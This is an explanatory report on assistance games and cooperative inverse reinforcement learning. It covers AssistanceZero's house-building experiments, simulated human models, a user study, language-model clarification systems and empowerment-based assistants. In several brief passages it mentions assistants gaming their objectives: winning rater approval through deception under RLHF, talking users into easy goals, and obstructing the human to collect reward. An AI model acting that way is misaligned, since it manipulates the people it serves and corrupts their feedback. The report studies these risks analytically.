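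A small example (not from any of these papers) shows why the human's policy can't, in general, ignore the robot's belief. A guest wants one of four drinks and has a red and a blue button. The robot can wait or serve a drink, which ends the game and earns 1 if the drink is the right one. Pressing a button doesn't change the world state. Under the best pair of policies, the first press narrows the options to two drinks and the second identifies the one she wants. With γ = 0.95, the robot serves in the third round and the pair earns 0.95², or 0.9025. The guest has to follow a different rule for her second press than for her first, and she knows which rule applies because the robot's belief has changed. If her policy could use only the state and θ, the drink she wants, she would have to choose between the buttons with the same probabilities every time. Two such presses can't reliably distinguish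 four drinks, and waiting for a third reduces the reward by another 5%.

The mistake has little effect on the experiments because Laidlaw and colleagues never compute an optimal human. Their best human models also break the assumption, since they remember earlier steps, but this doesn't invalidate the reduction either. The assistant has seen the same history as the human, so the designer can treat that history as part of the visible state.

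### Building a house with an assistant that can't see the plan

The test environment is the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a human and an assistant build a house out of blocks. Only the human can see the target house. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move in six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type in a chosen cell.

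Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. Waiting, moving, breaking and placing account for only about 12,000, so the total apparently includes handing blocks to the other player, an action from a version of the game they didn't use. Most actions are impossible at any given moment because players can reach only nearby cells.

The target houses come from a collection that people built freely in an earlier study, scaled down where necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues kept separate houses for training and testing, so an assistant can't succeed by memorising. The reward is the progress made in one step:

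$$r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here θ is the target house and d is the smallest number of placements and breakages needed to turn the current grid into it. A correct placement earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The formula printed in the paper has the two terms reversed, which would reward the players for moving the grid further from the target, but the surrounding text makes the intended sign clear.

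The assistant's help is valuable because training uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so blocks placed earlier count for more, and because an episode ends after 1,500 steps even if the house is incomplete. Without discounting, a finished house would be worth the same total no matter who built it or how long it took.

The building game has about 10^400 possible houses, but a program doesn't need to assign a probability to each one. The distance d is a sum over cells, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on how likely each block type is in that cell. The program can therefore work with 1,100 separate predictions, each over ten block types. The cooking game has far fewer goals, but it can't be split up this way because it gives a reward only for an exact combination of ingredients. The building game is still much harder than earlier assistance games, since the assistant has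 to infer unseen parts of a house from the few blocks the human has placed.

### Why trial and error failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, with a fixed human model that imitates recorded players. PPO plays many games and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It is *model-free*, meaning that it doesn't predict what will happen next.

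PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but when trained as an assistant that couldn't see the house, it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. If an assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs in a certain cell, placing it earns 0.2 on average, but any single attempt earns either 1 or −1, and the shared reward also includes whatever the human did in the same step. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the data is that placing blocks lowers the reward, and the assistant learns to stop.

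Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies. One was to reward the assistant only for its own placements and breakages. This reduces the noise, but the program is then no longer solving an assistance game. They warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the human from building, so it could place the blocks itself. They also tried adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With both changes and no memory in the network, the share of the house built by the PPO assistant rose to about 7%.

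The best PPO network's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8% when it was also trained to predict the house, so learning to predict the goal as a side task evidently wasn't enough to fix PPO's failure. AssistanceZero differs in that it uses the prediction to plan.

### Predicting first, then searching

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero has to know which position each move leads to and who wins. In an assistance POMDP, the next state depends on an unknown human action and the reward depends on an unknown θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network reads the history h of states and actions, and has four outputs, called heads:

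- the *policy head* proposes actions for the assistant;
- the *value head* estimates the total reward from here on;
- the *reward parameter head* predicts θ, as a distribution over block types for every cell;
- the *human action head* predicts what the human will do next.

Each simulation starts from the current history. At every step it selects the assistant's action with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\,\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

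As in POMCP, an action's score is its average result plus an exploration bonus based on the visit counts N. Here the bonus is also multiplied by the policy head's output, π^φ, which directs the search towards actions to which the network gives a high probability. This matters in a game with thousands of actions, because the search runs only 100 simulations per move in training.

The program then samples a human action from its prediction, computes the new state and extends the history to h′. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

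$$\hat r = \sum_\theta r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h')$$

The prediction uses h′ because the human's action is evidence about the house. If the simulated human puts glass in a wall, the network assigns a higher probability to glass there, so her placement usually counts as correct. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, it stops, takes the value head's estimate and updates the averages along its path.

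POMCP draws one hidden goal for each simulation, whereas AssistanceZero keeps its whole prediction of the goal and revises it as the simulated human acts. Its search can therefore account for the benefit of waiting to see what the human does before committing, which QMDP can't represent properly.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the prediction from h instead of h′ for the assistant's own blocks. The assistant chose without knowing θ, so its choice gives no extra information about the house, and both calculations give the same answer on average. The one based on h varies less because it doesn't depend on the sampled human action.

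After each batch of play, training reduces the following loss, averaged over time steps:

$$\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi^\phi\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V^\phi - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h) + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)$$

The first term moves the policy head towards the actions the search preferred, and the second moves the value estimate towards G, the discounted reward that followed. The third penalises the network for giving a low probability to the true house, and the fifth does the same for the human's actual action. The fourth penalises predictions that stray far from those the network made when it originally played the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had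 seen most recently.

The third term also explains how AssistanceZero avoids PPO's problem. The simulator has access to the true house, so after every episode it can give the network the correct prediction for each cell. This feedback is much richer than a stream of rewards. The assistant has no access to the true house when it is in use.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran each assistant with the same imitation-based human model on test houses for 1,000 episodes. A human action means that the model placed or broke a block.

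| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with the block-type signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when used | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

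With AssistanceZero, the pair finished more of the house while the human did about a fifth less building. Search is needed to train the network, but the last row shows that the trained network does as well without it, so AssistanceZero's advantage does not come from extra computation before each move.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. By the published settings, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps of play and PPO on about 4.9 million. But PPO also benefited from a search over 21 configurations, and the difference in training seems unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold gap.

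Removing the network's memory reduced the share of the house that AssistanceZero built from about 25% to nothing, as expected in a game where the assistant has to accumulate evidence. Removing the fourth loss term reduced the share to about 18%, but the error margins overlap, so the benefit of that term is less certain.

### Which human to train with

The imitation-based human was one of eight human models that Laidlaw and colleagues built. Two of the others are pure reward-maximisers, trained with PPO and AlphaZero to build houses alone. Three use *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what recorded players did next. The recordings cover 18 episodes with five people, who played alone in half the episodes and with an experienced player as the assistant in the other half. Each of the three models learned from one half or from both.

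The last three use piKL, a tree search guided by a behaviour-cloning model. The search looks for actions that earn reward, while the cloned policy keeps it close to what people tend to do.

The table compares the models with real players. *Cross-entropy* is the average of −log(probability) over the actions people took, so a lower figure means better prediction.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built in 10 min | House built in 20 min |
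|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Cloning, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

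The reward-maximising models predict people's actions very poorly. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 12.23 means that the PPO model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A uniform guess among 20,000 actions would give it 1 in 20,000. This is a serious warning for the theory, because a PPO model of this kind approximates the Boltzmann-rational human that much of the CIRL literature assumes.

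The cloning models predict single actions best but build too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slowness to small errors that accumulate until the model reaches situations the recordings don't cover. piKL predicts single actions a little less accurately but builds at nearly human speed. That match is partly due to tuning a setting that controls how far the search may depart from the cloned policy. piKL built faster than people with a looser setting and more slowly than people with a tighter one.

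To find out which model makes the best training partner, they trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximisers did worst. They used the piKL model built from all the data for the remaining experiments, even though the corresponding cloning model predicts people slightly better. Milli and Dragan had similarly found that a better predictor of people's routes was no better at inferring their goals.

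The chosen human model barely resembles the teacher in a solution to a CIRL game. Its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so planning never leads it to place a block to inform the assistant. Any communicative habits it has must come from the recordings of people who had a helper.

Even so, the trained assistant learns from corrections. In one episode it built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. The human doesn't have to be teaching on purpose, because breaking a wrong block earns her a reward of 1 anyway, and the assistant has learned what a broken block implies about the rest of the wall.

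### Comparison with imitation

Most AI assistants learn by imitation first, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants to compare against that also learn by imitation. The first resembles an autocomplete tool for programmers. They had the cloning model build 10,000 houses, removed the targets from the records and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant acts mainly when it is confident about what the human would do. To make the second, they trained the same network further on recordings of the expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and picked the best version from 540 combinations of settings.

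Neither rival assistant helped the piKL human model much. It took 245 actions alone, 240 with the first rival, and 241 with the fine-tuned one, which built 2.9% of the house. With AssistanceZero it took 179, and the assistant built 26.0% of the house. In all four cases, between 90% and 93% of the house was completed.

This is good evidence that practice in a simulator beats imitation when demonstrations are scarce. The fine-tuned assistant had expert examples from only nine episodes, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps with feedback on the true house. It is an open question how the two would compare if thousands of expert demonstrations were available.

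The experiment also lacks a full baseline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF involves a single agent and compares single responses. In the building game, more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a judge could hardly say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They add that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. Even if so, we don't know how an assistant trained on comparisons of longer stretches of building would have done. The building game therefore gives only indirect support to their suggestion that assistance games could replace RLHF for language models.

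### Sixteen people and a blueprint

The main test of a human model is whether the assistant trained with it helps real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 participants, each of whom built one test house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human player. The researchers varied the order of these four builds systematically so that growing familiarity with the house wouldn't favour any condition. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

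On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals are 0.3 to 0.5 either side, so even with the small sample, AssistanceZero rated clearly above the fine-tuned assistant and clearly below the expert.

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of this reduction in a graph but gives no percentage in the text. The 27% reduction with the piKL human isn't a substitute for that figure, because the assistant had trained with that model. In their comments, participants praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections and said that the fine-tuned assistant didn't help at all.

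This is stronger evidence than the 2018 cooking pilot, in which the experimenters told people which robot expected teaching. Here the participants had their own task, were not told to teach, and worked with an unlabelled assistant. But the study was favourable to the theory in one respect, because participants saw the target as a transparent blueprint over the building site and so knew θ exactly. Chan and colleagues showed in simulation how much can go wrong when a person is still finding out what she wants, as someone who designs a house while building it would be.

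### What "scalably solving" means

In the title *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, "solving" means finding a good approximate best response to one model of the human, not an optimal policy pair. Laidlaw and colleagues don't guarantee that the response is close to the best one. Convergence theorems for tree search don't provide that guarantee either, because they assume correct probabilities and a number of simulations that grows without limit, while AssistanceZero uses learned probabilities and runs 100 simulations.

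The result comes without a guarantee, so an upper limit would help in judging it. An assistant that could see the house would provide one, but the published comparisons don't include such an assistant, so we can't say how much of the possible help the 27% represents. The ratings of the human expert suggest that a good deal more help was possible.

The 63% guarantee for Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learners covers only single exchanges with a human who follows a prescribed algorithm. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it works with untrained people over hundreds of moves, which makes it clearly more useful today for anyone who wants to build an assistant.

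The weakness of this approach is that the human model stays fixed while people adapt to the assistant. The 18 recordings show people playing alone or with a human helper, so none show a player used to AssistanceZero. Someone who discovers that breaking one block makes the assistant clear a whole row will start breaking blocks for that purpose. The assistant may benefit, as literal robots do from people who teach them, or it may misread these actions because the recorded players took them for other reasons. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study built only one house with each assistant, so they had little time to develop such habits.

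## Assistance games in conversation

AssistanceZero could handle 10^400 possible houses because it predicted each cell of the grid separately. A person's goals in a conversation can't be divided into cells this way. A request to plan a birthday dinner might involve a budget, an allergy or a feud between two guests, and nobody can list every possibility in advance. The actions are messages, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, so a planner can't prepare a reply to everything the human might type. Recent systems use language models to propose a few likely goals and messages, and reason about those.

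### A proposal for training language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper on the building game by proposing a way to apply assistance games to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description that the assistant can't see. One language model would receive the description and play the user, and another would judge how well the assistant did the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the code should pass.

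Researchers have proposed assistance games as a replacement for RLHF, in which an assistant can win approval by deceiving the people who rate it. Because RLHF rates each response on its own, it also discourages the assistant from asking questions, which don't complete any of the task by themselves. In an assistance game, asking a question is worthwhile if it leads to better work later.

Even with access to the task, the recipe's judge can accept a plausible but wrong answer, though tests make that less likely. The assistant also learns to serve a simulated user, whose messages may differ from those real people write. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try the recipe. The systems described below use parts of it, but none trains an assistant this way from start to finish.

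### Goals that change along the way

A CIRL game keeps θ fixed, but people often work out what they want as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then settles on a vanilla cake for 12, then rules out dairy. In the paper's *Open-Universe Assistance Game*, θ is a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change at every step, and the reward is the number of current goals the players have satisfied.

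If the assistant's messages influence which goals the user adopts, an assistant that maximised this reward exactly would gain by talking people into many easy goals, which it could not do if θ were fixed.

Ma and colleagues' program, GOOD, doesn't maximise the reward exactly, and they don't claim that it is optimal or that it converges. After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two wins and the other gets two losses. In a tie, each gets one win if both seem likely and one loss if they don't. A set that beats two rivals and loses to a third has four wins and two losses, so its estimated win rate is two thirds. The language model then chooses an action, guided by the sets with high and well-supported win rates. It may choose to ask a question,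 but the program never calculates what the answer would be worth.

A separate test suggests that proposing goals is harder than ranking them. For 30 multiple-choice questions, Ma and colleagues supplied 20 candidate goals, some of which were rewordings of the right answer. Pairwise comparison ranked a correct goal first every time, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model wrote the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that answered directly without tracking goals.

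In the main experiments, the assistant shopped for groceries, moved objects around a simulated home or wrote code for simulated users. The baselines were agents that worked from the full conversation or from a summary of it. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat them on the task, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is modest evidence, because the best of several configurations can beat a baseline by luck. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but that score penalises any system that doesn't display its goals.

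### When a question is worth asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides the calculation that GOOD lacks. Its program, REVOIR, fixes a model of the user, which turns the conversation into an assistance POMDP. In the question-answering version, REVOIR's belief is a list of five intentions the user might have, described in words. A language model proposes these intentions and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The same language model simulates a user with each intention and estimates how well an answer would serve that user.

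REVOIR compares the value of asking with the value of acting now:

$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C_{\text{ask}}$$

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + P_{\text{cor}}\big(\mathbb{E}[R(b'')] - C_{\text{cor}}\big)$$

The expected value of acting on the updated belief b′ is the question's *value of information*. C_ask is the cost to the user of reading and answering the question. R(b) is the expected reward for acting immediately. The user then corrects the assistant with probability P_cor, at a cost of C_cor, and the assistant tries again with belief b″. If the conversation ends when the assistant acts, P_cor is 0. REVOIR asks only if V_ask is higher than V_act.

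Suppose someone asks an assistant who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. There is a 70% chance that they mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and a 30% chance they mean the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The assistant scores 1 for giving the right name and loses 0.1 for asking which film they mean.

- If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, "Gwenn" is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant asks.
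- If the user can correct a wrong name at a cost of 0.1, "Gwenn" is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant answers at once.
- If a correction costs 0.4, "Gwenn" is worth 0.88, and the assistant asks again.

QMDP can't make this comparison, because it assumes that the assistant will learn the intention anyway. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose a user wants one of four equally likely drinks, serving the right one earns a reward of 1, and each yes-or-no question reduces the reward by 0.3. One question raises the chance of serving the right drink from ¼ to ½, a gain of less than 0.3, so REVOIR guesses. Two questions would identify the drink and leave a reward of 0.4, more than the ¼ expected from guessing.

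A common alternative is to choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to train a model to ask questions. Information gain doesn't measure how useful the information is. If Gwenn had starred in both films, finding out which one the user meant would reduce uncertainty just as much but wouldn't improve the answer.

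Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. The table gives averages per conversation between a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a simulated user who could correct it. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Same program, using information gain | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
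| Ask until fairly certain | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct (reasons in words before each step) | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Model that has seen the true answer | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main benefit here is that it saves the user effort. Its answers were about as good as ReAct's, but it needed fewer than half as many questions and corrections. When users couldn't correct it, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions under the same limits on message length, so it relies on corrections when they are available.

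With another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly beat every method that asked questions. The model tended to list answers for several interpretations, and the grading didn't penalise length. A long answer can therefore replace a question, if the user doesn't mind reading it.

The gains were larger in a cooking simulation where users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 42.9%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Asking at every opportunity took 22 questions and satisfied 50.8%, while a model given the preferences satisfied 65.5%.

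All these users were simulated. When people reviewed 89 of the factual conversations, they agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore offer fewer corrections than the simulated users in REVOIR's tests did.

### Training a model to infer goals

REVOIR needs many calls to a language model for each decision. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to infer goals in a single pass. The model observes physical actions instead of dialogue, but the possible goals are also too numerous to list.

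The model outputs several hypotheses m_i about what the person wants, each with a probability q_i. In training it earns the reward

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions}\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

A planner or a language model estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each hypothesis, so training doesn't require anyone to record what people really wanted. For a given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. For example, if the products in the square brackets are 0.03 and 0.01, the best probabilities are ¾ and ¼. Without the second term, which measures the spread of the probabilities, the model would get the highest reward by assigning all the probability to the first hypothesis.

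That second term matters in practice. In simulated household tasks, an assistant using the trained model sped up the simulated person's work by 19.1%, but by only 5.2% when Zhang and colleagues left the term out of training. The untrained model gave a speedup of 2.3%, and the much larger Gemini-3-Flash gave 17.7%. In a study with 12 people, the speedups were 19.7% for MindZero, 2.6% for the untrained model and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant. MindZero's advantage is therefore that it makes a small, cheap model an effective assistant.

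MindZero only infers the goal, and a separate planner chooses how to help. In Zhang and colleagues' general formula, the assistant mixes its plans for the possible goals according to how probable each goal is. Like QMDP, this formula gives the assistant no reason to act just to find out what the person wants.

### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant could also avoid inferring goals and simply try to keep the human's options open. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise the human's *effective empowerment*:

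$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about a later state s⁺ from the human's current action. If boxes block all but one exit from a room, her choice of direction makes no difference and I is 0. If the assistant clears a second exit and she uses the two equally often, I can reach 1 bit. The algorithm learns to estimate how much more likely her action makes each later state, and rewards the assistant for increasing that influence.

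Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

J is the human's expected reward, averaged over many reward functions she might have. The theorem assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states of the world, that every state is reachable, and that γ is close enough to 1. Under these assumptions, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for J, but J itself may not rise. Even if it does, a particular person may be worse off, because J is an average over goals. The even spread is also unrealistic, since people care far more about some states than others.

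They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated humans. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91.3, while a baseline that inferred the human's reward scored 39.2. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69.3, so the baseline was too weak to show that empowerment is better than good goal inference. The method also beat both alternatives in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

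In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming. Their assistant learns to write predictable code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. For training, they take existing programs and select the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stays above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80. If the next tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is 0.855 after two tokens and 0.77 after three, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first two.

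This relates to empowerment because a choice can't reveal more about the future than the uncertainty in the choice. A predictable token therefore has little influence on the rest of the program, and the programmer loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But a token that is hard to predict, such as a variable name, may also matter little, so the assistant will sometimes stop for trivial decisions.

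With one simulated programmer, the trained assistant raised the share of problems solved to 17.6%, from 7.0% with the best baseline. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people compare it with the untrained model, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so by these averages each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the untrained model's. People seem to have liked it because it interrupted less and they had less to delete. Neither assistant reasoned explicitly about the programmer's goal, so the study doesn't test empowerment against goal inference.

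Empowerment does not distinguish between influence that people want and influence that they don't. Suppose an assistant can install one of two control panels. The first sets a row of lamps to any of 1,000 patterns that nobody cares about, which gives the user about 10 bits of influence. The second has a button for tea and a button for coffee, which gives 1 bit. An assistant that maximises empowerment installs the first panel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this kind of failure can be arbitrarily bad.

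Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that measuring how clearly outcomes reveal a person's goal isn't enough. If someone swaps the wires so that the tea button gives coffee, an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the user wanted, but a user who trusts the labels never gets it. They conclude that a guarantee has to start from whether people can attain their goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, based on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, so the assistant doesn't need to know which one a person has.

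Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might hinder that decision. Assisting one person can also reduce other people's agency, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures this loss by falls in their empowerment.

### Users who adapt

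None of these systems computes how the human would change her strategy in response to the assistant's. REVOIR's simulated user reacts to each message but follows a fixed rule. GOOD estimates the user's goals without solving for the user's half of the game. MindZero lacks recursive reasoning between agents, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Myers and colleagues allow the human to keep learning alongside the assistant, but the assistant measures her influence under her current behaviour and doesn't predict what she will learn.

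In conversation, people can adapt to an assistant within a few messages. A user who notices that it always asks for the date of a booking may stop including it. An assistant that anticipated this would know that she still has a date in mind and expects to be asked. An assistant with a fixed model of her might conclude from the omission that any date will do.

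## Did the solvers repair the theory or open new tests?

The assistants that now work best use fixed models of their users, whereas in the 2016 game the human plans around the robot. A sceptic could say that the solvers were repairing the theory, since theorists defined a problem that nobody could solve, spent years making small cases solvable, and then had their biggest success with a different problem. A supporter could reply that nobody can test a theory before working out what it implies, and that the solvers did that.

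The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who wrote about subjects such as physics and chemistry, proposed a way to decide disputes of this kind. The application of his terms to CIRL below is this report's own.

### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos set out his account in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He judged *research programmes*, or series of related theories, rather than single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light. When an observation conflicts with the programme, its supporters change the belt and keep the core.

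Since any theory can survive this way, Lakatos asked what the changes achieve. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a *novel fact*, one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. It is empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of the new predictions. A series of changes is a *progressive problemshift* if it meets both conditions and *degenerating* if it fails either one.

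*Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a radio talk, gives Halley's comet as its example of progress. Halley used Newton's theory and a short stretch of the comet's path to calculate that it would return in 72 years, and it did. The talk's example of degeneration is Marxism. Lakatos argued that Marxists explained their failed predictions only afterwards, for instance by devising a theory of imperialism to account for workers' rising living standards.

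Lakatos didn't count another example of something already known as progress. If someone knows that swan A is white, learning that swan B is white is not a novel fact in his sense. Adding an unrelated true claim to a theory doesn't count either, because the claim has to be connected to the rest of the theory by more than the word "and". But Lakatos also asked critics to be patient with young research programmes, which may take decades to produce a confirmed prediction.

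### Whether the test fits a solver

In Lakatos's terms, a solver belongs to a programme's *heuristic*, the plan for developing its theories, which relies on mathematical techniques. It is not part of the core or the belt, because the modified Bellman update is mathematics about a kind of game, and no observation could confirm or refute it.

Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun. His third law ruled this out, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, and later replaced the points with balls. No observation prompted the change to balls, but according to Lakatos its mathematical difficulties delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Lakatos credited Newton's programme with stimulating mathematics, including much of the development of calculus.

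A programme can create its own difficulties without degenerating, as long as solving them leads to predictions that come true. Newton's theory created the problem of the balls, just as the 2016 reduction created the problem of decision rules.

CIRL is an awkward case because it is partly a proposal for how to build machines, and a proposal is neither true nor false. But it implies a testable claim, that machines built this way will serve people better than machines built in other ways. Its hard core is the idea that a machine should pursue the human's reward while uncertain what that reward is, and learn about it from her behavior. The protective belt contains the assumptions that the human knows θ, is rational, and anticipates how the robot will interpret her. Researchers have since relaxed all three assumptions.

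Lakatos would not have counted the original assumptions against the programme. He thought Newton must have known that his first models were false, and he used the word "model" for a version that researchers expect to replace. Malik and colleagues treated the assumption of a rational human this way when they called it unrealistic and set out to relax it.

Another philosopher of science, Larry Laudan, proposed a measure that suits a design proposal better. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he judged theories by the number and importance of the problems they solve, minus the number and importance of the problems they create. Conceptual problems count as well as empirical ones, so a solver can be progress even if it leads to no novel prediction. But a theory makes no net progress by removing a difficulty that it introduced itself.

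### The case for repair

The sceptic can argue that the difficulty comes from how a solution is defined. The exponential number of decision rules came from the 2016 reduction, and the 2018 update removed it without changing the game. The definition also explains the difficulty of single exchanges, where the robot's best response to a given human is easy to compute and the problem that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved NP-hard is choosing both policies together. But it doesn't explain all the difficulty of long exchanges, because Fern and Tadepalli's problem, which has no coordinator and fixes the human's behaviour, is still PSPACE-complete over many rounds.

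The sceptic can also point out that the solvers did not discover teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already derived it in 2016, and stressed that it follows from the shared reward, without anyone having to make teaching one of the human's objectives. The cook who waits in the 2018 kitchen looks like another example of the same result. The one difference is that she teaches while both players are making the meal, whereas the human in the paperclip game teaches before the robot acts. This extends the earlier result, but nobody who knew that result would have thought the extension improbable.

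A more serious charge is that the solver that scaled up in 2025 left out the human who adapts, and didn't use the 2018 update. Lakatos objected to saving a theory by reinterpreting its words so that it claims less. Laidlaw and colleagues used "solving" an assistance game to mean finding a good response to one model of the human, and so dropped the prediction that people will adapt their behaviour to inform the robot. But they also made a prediction that nobody could have tested before, that an assistant trained on a model of a few recorded players would save work for people who weren't among them.

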